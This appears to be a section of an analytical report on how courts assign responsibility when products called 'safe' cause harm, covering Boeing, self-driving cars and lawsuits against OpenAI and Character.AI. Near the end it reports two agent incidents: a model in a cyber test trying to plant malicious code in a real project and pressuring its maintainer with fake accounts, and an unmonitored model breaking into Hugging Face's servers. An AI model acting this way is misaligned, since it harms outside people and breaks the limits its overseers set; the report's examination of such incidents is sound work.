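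In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States by deceiving the FAA group that set pilot training. The charge did not depend on whether the airplane was safe. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled the group about MCAS. It agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines, and prosecutors agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing complied with the agreement.

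In 2024 prosecutors decided that Boeing had broken the agreement. The company agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal, and in 2025 the Justice Department negotiated another that avoided a conviction. Wicho (2025), in *Boeing se libra, probablemente para siempre, del juicio* ("Boeing escapes trial, probably forever"), reports that the judge dismissed the case in November at the government's request, although he disagreed with it.

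Prosecutors tried one person, Mark Forkner, the 737's former chief technical pilot. They accused him of fraud for misleading the FAA about MCAS, and a Texas jury acquitted him in March 2022. His lawyers argued that he was a scapegoat and that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the redesign. Juries don't explain acquittals, so nobody can be sure this argument persuaded them, but it is consistent with the House committee's evidence. The engineer who approved the redesign said he didn't know basic facts about it either. It is hard to prove that any one employee lied when knowledge is divided among many.

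In the civil suits over the Ethiopian crash, Boeing accepted responsibility in 2021 and admitted that the airplane had an unsafe condition, which left juries to decide how much it owed. One jury awarded $29 million to the family of a United Nations engineer, according to Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*. Law360's *Boeing, UN Worker's Family Set For 3rd Ethiopian Air Trial* reports that two other Illinois federal juries had already heard such claims.

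Investors who accused Boeing of concealing the MAX's safety problems have had less success. Law360's *4th Circ. Overturns Class Cert. In Boeing Investor Case* reports that an appeals court, based on the record before it, refused to let them sue as a group. The court applied a procedural standard from a 2013 Supreme Court ruling, which does not concern the meaning of "safe".

### Three car crashes

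In March 2018 an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the backup driver, whose job was to watch the road, had been looking at her phone. It also criticized Uber's safety culture. The software was not designed to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks, and Uber disabled the car's factory-installed emergency braking whenever the computer was driving.

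Prosecutors announced in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. The job title "safety driver" may have helped focus attention on her, but the legal outcome resulted from the duty that came with the job. Uber had designed a system that detected hazards badly, then made one bored person responsible for catching its mistakes. An accident investigator could criticize both Uber and the driver, but only the driver was held criminally responsible.

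In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, as it was programmed to do after a collision, and dragged her about 20 feet. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the vehicles were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

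The state therefore did use the word "safe" to justify taking cars off the road. But the federal penalties that followed were for concealment. Cruise admitted sending regulators a false report that left out the dragging, and it paid a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement. A full report would not have made the car any safer, but Cruise might have kept more of the regulators' trust.

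The case against Tesla came closest to being a dispute over wording. In April 2019, near Key Largo, Florida, a driver using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, reached down for a phone he had dropped. The car ran through an intersection and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 percent responsible and the driver 67 percent. Tesla's share of the damages was about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages.

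The plaintiffs argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for, and that its name and promotion led people to trust it too much. Tesla replied that the driver was solely to blame because he had his foot on the accelerator, overriding the system's speed control, and said it would appeal. The jury had to decide whether the design was defective and the warnings inadequate, and a misleading name is relevant to the warnings. But the jury divided responsibility between Tesla and the driver, who each had a duty, and it could have done so even if the product had been called "Lane Assistant".

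### Whether the meaning of "safe" decided these cases

The table gives the most likely explanation of each outcome.

| Case | Who answered | For what | What the outcome mostly turned on |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC order on Boeing | Boeing and its former chief executive | Misleading investors | A public claim of safety, and a hidden finding that contradicted it |
| Criminal charge against Boeing | Boeing, which paid but was not convicted | Deceiving the FAA | Concealed facts |
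| Trial of the technical pilot | Nobody | Alleged fraud | Probably who knew what |
| Ethiopian Airlines suits | Boeing | The deaths | Boeing's admission that the airplane was unsafe |
| Uber in Tempe | The backup driver | Endangerment | Allocation of duties |
| Cruise in San Francisco | Cruise | Unsafe vehicles and a false report | The car's behavior and concealed facts |
| Tesla in Florida | Tesla and the driver | Defective design, poor warnings and inattention | Allocation of duties, with some dispute over a name |

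A skeptic could say this table refutes the idea that shifting meanings of "safe" weaken accountability. No company in these cases clearly escaped because the word had two meanings. Prosecutors charged Boeing with deceiving the FAA, which didn't require them to define safety. When a court has to judge a product, it applies a legal test, such as whether the design was defective. In the two cases where the word was prominent, the SEC order and the Cruise suspension, it worked against the company. On this reading, people who want more accountability should demand disclosure and clear duties rather than try to settle the definition of "safe".

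This argument is mostly right about what happens after an accident but less convincing about what happens before one, because the definition of "safe" affects which facts anyone has to disclose. Boeing could keep the ten-second test to itself partly because the FAA checked whether the airplane complied with regulations, and no rule required Boeing to report that result. If the FAA had required Boeing to disclose everything it knew about how MCAS could hurt someone, withholding the test would have been an obvious violation. Still, the House committee's remedy was a duty to disclose such results, and Congress can impose that duty without redefining "safe".

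Seven outcomes are too few to settle whether a vague word can protect a company, particularly because these are famous cases in which investigators uncovered a great deal. If a vague word ever protected a company completely, there may have been no trial to study.

An experiment with mock juries would provide better evidence. Researchers would describe the same fatal crash to several hundred people and vary only what the carmaker had advertised. Some would read that the company had called the car "safe", others that it had said the car met every federal safety standard, and others that it had said the car would brake for pedestrians in crosswalks but might miss them elsewhere. If jurors held the company less responsible after either of the two vaguer claims, shifting meanings would be weakening accountability. If they held it more responsible, as the SEC order suggests they might, companies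 would have a selfish reason to be specific.

Researchers could use aviation records to test the claim about disclosure. A December 2020 law requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical features and failures of a new design, including how they expect pilots to respond. Researchers could count how often these disclosures have led to changes in a system that already met the regulations. Many changes would mean that compliant systems had contained hidden hazards for years. If there were very few, the MAX was probably an unusual case of a company that had the crucial fact and didn't pass it on.

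## Who answers when an AI model causes harm

After an air crash, investigators establish the causes and leave blame to the courts. When an AI model causes harm, the courts have to establish the causes as well as assign blame. As of early December 2026, no body had the settled authority over harm from AI models that the NTSB has over aircraft accidents. What the public knows about a case usually comes from the developer, from the people suing it, or from documents that had to be disclosed because of a lawsuit. Many of the suits concern chatbots, and some plaintiffs quote the company's safety assurances against it.

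### Four ways to sue

Suppose the developer of the hospital model had advertised it as "safe", and a patient died after the model recommended a wrong dose. The patient's family, or a state acting for the public, could take four main kinds of legal action.

Consumer protection law deals with what a company tells its customers. Florida's statute, for example, covers statements and omissions "likely to mislead the consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances". An advertisement for an AI model could break this law even if the model had never hurt anyone.

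A design-defect claim is about the product, so under strict liability a company can lose even if it was careful. Plaintiffs may argue that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, that its risks outweighed its benefits, or that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm. As an alternative design, the family could point to a simple program that blocks any dose above a published maximum.

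For failure to warn, the family would argue that the developer knew about the wrong doses and didn't tell the hospital. For negligence, they would have to show that the developer took less than reasonable care, perhaps by never testing the model on dosing.

Only the consumer protection claim depends directly on what "safe" means. But advertising a model as "safe" can also affect a design claim, because it influences how much safety an ordinary consumer expects.

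### When "safe" is only puffery

US courts generally don't hold companies to vague praise, which lawyers call puffery, because no sensible buyer relies on it. In 2000 a federal appeals court ruled that Papa John's slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery on its own, but that advertisements comparing the chain's sauce and dough with Pizza Hut's had given it a factual and misleading meaning. Papa John's still won because Pizza Hut hadn't shown that the claim affected what people bought.

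A company that says safety is "core to our mission" can fairly argue that this is puffery too. The claim that a chatbot "helps keep teens safe by default" is closer to a statement of fact, since it names a group of users and a setting. If a company promised that its chatbot would end any conversation in which a teenager asked for help with self-harm, anyone could test the promise, and a single saved conversation might disprove it.

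The rule therefore gives companies a reason to be vague, as do California's penalties for breaking a safety plan. A developer that published an error rate would give future plaintiffs a standard to hold it to, while a rival that advertised only a "safe" model could argue that the word was puffery.

This protection has limits. Parents can't judge a chatbot's safety by trying it once, so they may take "safe" more seriously than pizza buyers take "better". A company may also lose the protection if it gives an assurance while knowing of a specific danger that contradicts it, as Boeing did when it praised the 737 MAX.

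### Florida's suit

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. News From The States reports that the complaint opens with a screenshot of OpenAI's parental controls policy, which reads "Built with safety in mind," and that the state's first words are "Not so."

The ten counts in the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) cover all four routes and others, such as fraud and public nuisance. The state objects to three kinds of safety statement: that safety is central to OpenAI's mission, that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default", and that OpenAI tests its models adequately. On testing, the state alleges that OpenAI cut months of safety work on its GPT-4o model to one week so it could launch the model a day before Google released a rival.

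OpenAI's website defines safety as "the practice of enabling AI's positive impacts by mitigating the negative ones". That describes an activity, which a company could carry out and still sell a product that hurts people. Florida treats safety as a result, saying ChatGPT is unsafe for teenagers because using it can lead to self-harm, cognitive decline and behavioral addiction. Both sides could be right by their own definitions, so the deception count may depend on which definition a reasonable parent would have in mind.

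The state also shifts the meaning. Its design-defect count lists human extinction among the dangers that outweigh ChatGPT's benefits, because OpenAI and Altman have warned of it. But the 2015 Altman blog post that the complaint quotes on this subject was about superhuman machine intelligence. A warning about a future system is poor evidence that a chatbot already on sale is defectively designed.

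Some of the state's other evidence is also weaker than it seems. The complaint cites a study in which people who used AI to diagnose themselves were wrong as often as people who relied on their own judgment. This counts against advertising ChatGPT as a health adviser, but it doesn't show that the chatbot made anyone's diagnosis worse. The state also quotes OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which warned that the model might respond to unsafe requests by "giving advice on committing crimes". The quotation shows that OpenAI knew of the danger but also disclosed it publicly. That would be a weak defense against the deception count, since few parents read technical reports.

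Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each willful violation, so the total will depend on how a court counts violations. The maximum would be $10 billion if the court counted one for each of a million misled users, but only $200,000, a very small sum for OpenAI, if it counted one for each of 20 advertisements.

So far the rulings have been about procedure. A federal judge returned the case to the Florida courts in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Two weeks later the state asked for a temporary injunction. It wants the court to keep minors off ChatGPT and to bar OpenAI from misrepresenting the product's safety or developing new models without independent safeguards (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). The state's lawyers pointed out that OpenAI's leaders had themselves called for limits: "They have asked the government to tie them to the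 mast."

This argument could discourage companies from being candid, because a chief executive who never mentioned any danger would have given the state nothing to quote. Altman's support for a general slowdown also doesn't imply that he wanted a Florida court to impose one on OpenAI alone.

### Eight more states

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia separately sued OpenAI in their own state courts. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that they accuse the company of designing ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and of misleading consumers about its safety. They say the chatbot can reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice and encourage users to harm themselves or others.

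The parties again use "safe" differently. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, complaining that OpenAI "claims ChatGPT is safe" while the chatbot gives dangerous advice. OpenAI answered that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, and that "no system can be perfect". Bird objects to what the chatbot does to people, while OpenAI compares its precautions with its competitors'. A product can have the best protections in its industry and still be too dangerous for children if the industry's standard is low.

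Some of the states also want to restrict OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can show that they are aligned with human values. That remedy doesn't fit the rest of the case. A state could prove every allegation about teenagers and medical advice without showing that self-improving AI is dangerous, and a model that passed an alignment test might still give bad medical advice. A court that found deception would have good reason to order honest advertising and better protection for minors, but it would need separate evidence to restrict research.

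According to the same article, a similar use of consumer protection law has already won $942 million from Meta. This suggests that a state can win large sums from a technology company without first settling what "safe" means, although social media and chatbots may harm people in different ways.

### Raine and Garcia

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco. They allege that ChatGPT helped him plan his death and offered to help write a note. Their *First Amended Complaint* includes claims for design defect and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence.

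OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. The company says that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025). It also blamed his "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of the product, citing terms that prohibit using it for self-harm (Lawler, *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT*, 2025). The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", according to ThePrint.

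The 100 referrals are relevant, because a chatbot that had never mentioned help would be worse, but they don't excuse any messages that assisted him. They may even suggest that the system detected the danger many times while the conversations continued. "Unforeseeable" is the weakest part of the defense, because a company that writes a rule against using its product for self-harm has foreseen that someone might. The defense on causation is stronger, because a jury would have to decide what would have happened without the chatbot.

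The family's best evidence of a safer design may be ChatGPT's handling of copyrighted material. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports the allegation that OpenAI had technology to block requests for such material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. If that is true, OpenAI will struggle to argue that it couldn't block those conversations, though it could still argue that cutting off a suicidal teenager might do more harm than continuing to talk.

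On the day the family sued, OpenAI said in a post that its top priority was "making sure ChatGPT doesn't make a hard moment worse". The post came too late for Adam to have relied on it, but it states a more demanding aim than giving out a crisis line number, and future plaintiffs could quote it.

In Garcia v. Character Technologies, filed in 2024, Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide following months of conversations with its chatbots. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the claims proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. She also declined, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

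| Case | Safety statement or measure at issue | What the company means by it | What the plaintiff says safety requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida v. OpenAI | "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default"; safety as "core to our mission" | OpenAI works to reduce harm | Using ChatGPT doesn't lead teenagers to self-harm, addiction or cognitive decline |
| Eight states v. OpenAI | OpenAI's assurances that ChatGPT is safe | It has better protections than many rivals | It doesn't give dangerous advice or encourage harm |
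| Raine v. OpenAI | Messages urging the user to seek help, and terms that prohibit use for self-harm | The chatbot pointed to help, and users must follow the rules | The design prevents the chatbot from assisting a suicide |
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | An app-store rating that once allowed 12-year-olds, and notices that the characters were fictional | Users knew that no real person was talking | The app doesn't draw a child into a harmful attachment |

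### Whether a chatbot is a product

Conway's ruling doesn't bind other judges, and OpenAI is contesting the point. Families of people killed in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University allege that ChatGPT helped the gunman. In Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, OpenAI argues that it isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information, and that ChatGPT can't be a defective product because it isn't a product. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports its further defense that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. OpenAI also claims free speech protection, which one victim's widow disputes in Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

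If courts accept OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT isn't a product, plaintiffs will lose their strict liability claims. They would have to rely more on negligence and on consumer protection law, where the company's own words are the main evidence. The meaning of "safe" would therefore matter more in later cases.

Two other rulings have left cases pending without deciding who is right. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself, reasoning that parallel cases in the state courts would not resolve all the claims, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports. Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a February order on coordinating the California state cases, lists Raine with at least eight others. Its title is an administrative label, not a ruling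 that ChatGPT is a product.

### Two incidents with AI agents

Chatbot cases at least have an identifiable victim who can sue. In two 2026 incidents involving AI agents, which act on computers with little supervision, the people closest to each incident also investigated it.

In July the UK's AI Security Institute tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. During the test, the model tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. It published its findings in October as *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Anthropic's own account, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

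The incident could also count as a testing error, since the institute ran the test with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. That label would make the institute look responsible, while "alignment failure" makes Anthropic look responsible because it trained the model. The institute therefore had an interest in choosing "alignment failure", but it also collected evidence for that label. When it replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real and unrelated person, the model did not attack less often, so confusion about whether the target was real is unlikely to explain the attack. Anthropic also agreed with the label, which adds some support because the label reflects badly on its own product. Both labels can still be right, since better containment would have stopped a badly behaved model from reaching anyone.

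In the other incident, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI was both the developer and the tester, so responsibility could not shift to another organization however the incident was labeled. OpenAI said it wasn't monitoring the model because it had underestimated it, which makes the incident a mistake in forecasting and oversight. Florida cites the incident as evidence that OpenAI's products are unsafe. *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (Sutton, 2026) reports that the state's motion describes systems that broke their constraints and entered other organizations' servers, sometimes without OpenAI's knowledge. News reports mostly call the event a breach, a security term, although no outside attacker was involved.

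Constantin reports that OpenAI has since made monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs. The system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and it adds roughly 20 percent to the computing needed. If Hugging Face sued for negligence, it could argue that a careful company would have introduced the monitoring earlier, despite the extra computing. But US courts generally don't let a plaintiff use a later improvement to prove earlier carelessness, because this could discourage improvements. If the company denies that the precaution was feasible, courts may admit the improvement as evidence that it was.

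An outside investigator could have checked whether OpenAI had earlier warnings about the model, as investigators did with Boeing's ten-second test. California's reporting law might not have covered the break-in, and even if it had, a report to a state office is not an investigation. According to Stan, Florida's motion cites a news report that OpenAI and Anthropic were looking into tens of thousands of incidents. Most of those are probably minor, but the companies decide which ones to make public.

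### Tying liability to safety documents

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) proposes to make developers' documents matter in court. Throughout a model's development, the developer would record its tests, its safety decisions and any unexpected abilities the model showed. It would also write a safety case for each major release. A federal body would certify developers that met the standard and cap their liability. The cap is modeled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits what US nuclear operators owe after an accident to the most insurance the industry can obtain.

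Kierans and colleagues also argue that voluntary standards already have legal force in the United States. They cite a 1932 case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Few tugboats carried one, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care, because a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. By the same reasoning, an AI company can't defend itself by showing that its competitors are equally careless. NIST's voluntary guidance for generative AI suggests having a plan to halt the development or deployment of a system that poses unacceptable risk. They conclude that a company without such a plan is probably already breaching its duty of care.

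The tugboat case supports the general point, but the conclusion goes too far. NIST lets companies apply its framework to suit their needs, and Kierans and colleagues themselves write elsewhere that courts "may" treat it as evidence of reasonable practice. A plaintiff must also show that the breach caused the harm. A company with no plan for halting a dangerous model has been careless, but that may not have caused its chatbot to give a teenager bad advice.

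A more serious drawback of a liability cap is that it gives developers less reason to spend money preventing the largest disasters. If a certified developer's liability stops at $20 billion and a disaster costs $100 billion, victims or taxpayers bear the other $80 billion. Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that a cap doesn't reduce risk, but they value it because predictable liability would persuade companies to accept certification voluntarily. That trade is reasonable only if certification makes models much safer, which it may not do if certifiers mainly check paperwork, since a certifier of that kind could have approved the Nimrod.

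Better records can also hurt the company that keeps them. Boeing's internal documents became the main evidence against it, and a cautious lawyer might advise an AI developer to write less down. Kierans and colleagues reply that good records prove due care, which is true for a company that acted on what it found. To get other companies to keep good records, the law would have to make missing records a greater legal risk than damaging ones. The European Union considered such a rule in its proposed AI Liability Directive. A court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system and, if the company refused, presumed that it had breached its duty of care unless it proved otherwise. The European Commission dropped the proposal in 2025.

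This presumption is more promising than the cap, and legislators could extend it to advertising. If a company called its model "safe" without specifying a harm, a use and a level of risk, courts could interpret the word as broadly as a reasonable customer might. Companies might respond to this legal risk by avoiding the word, which would do little damage if they published error rates instead.

### Whether courts need a definition

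As the aircraft and car cases suggested, courts can assign responsibility even if engineers, AI companies and philosophers haven't agreed on what "safe" means. In the case brought by Adam Raine's parents, a jury can decide whether a careful company would have let a chatbot discuss suicide with a child for months.

The argument for liability is convincing when harm has already happened to an identifiable person. It is weaker for a catastrophe, because the company that caused it might be unable to pay and many of the victims might be dead. Kierans and colleagues admit that lawsuits can't prevent all harm, since they come after it, and that regulation is needed as well. Other developers also learn little from a general verdict. If a jury found ChatGPT defective without explaining why, another company wouldn't know whether to add age checks, end certain conversations or stop selling to teenagers.

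### Rulings and tests that would help

Florida's deception count could directly test the puffery defense, because the state challenges both a vague statement about OpenAI's mission and the more specific "safe by default". If the court dismissed the claim about the mission but let a jury consider the other, companies would learn that vagueness protects them. If both claims went to a jury, leaving "safe" undefined would protect companies less than many of them probably assume.

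A survey could show how much "safe by default" misleads people. Researchers would show the advertisement to half of a group of two thousand parents, then ask all of them what they expected ChatGPT to do if a teenager mentioned suicide. If the advertisement made parents much more likely to expect ChatGPT to refuse to assist or to alert an adult, Florida's reading of "safe" would be the ordinary one. If it made little difference, OpenAI could argue that the phrase changed nobody's expectations.

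An independent team could replay each agent incident, changing only the safeguards, the monitoring or the model's instructions. If the model still attacked outsiders after being clearly told not to, "alignment failure" would be the right label, and the developer should answer for the training. If it attacked only when the instructions were ambiguous, whoever designed the test would deserve more of the blame. The team would need the original model and complete records, and only the developer can currently decide whether to provide them.
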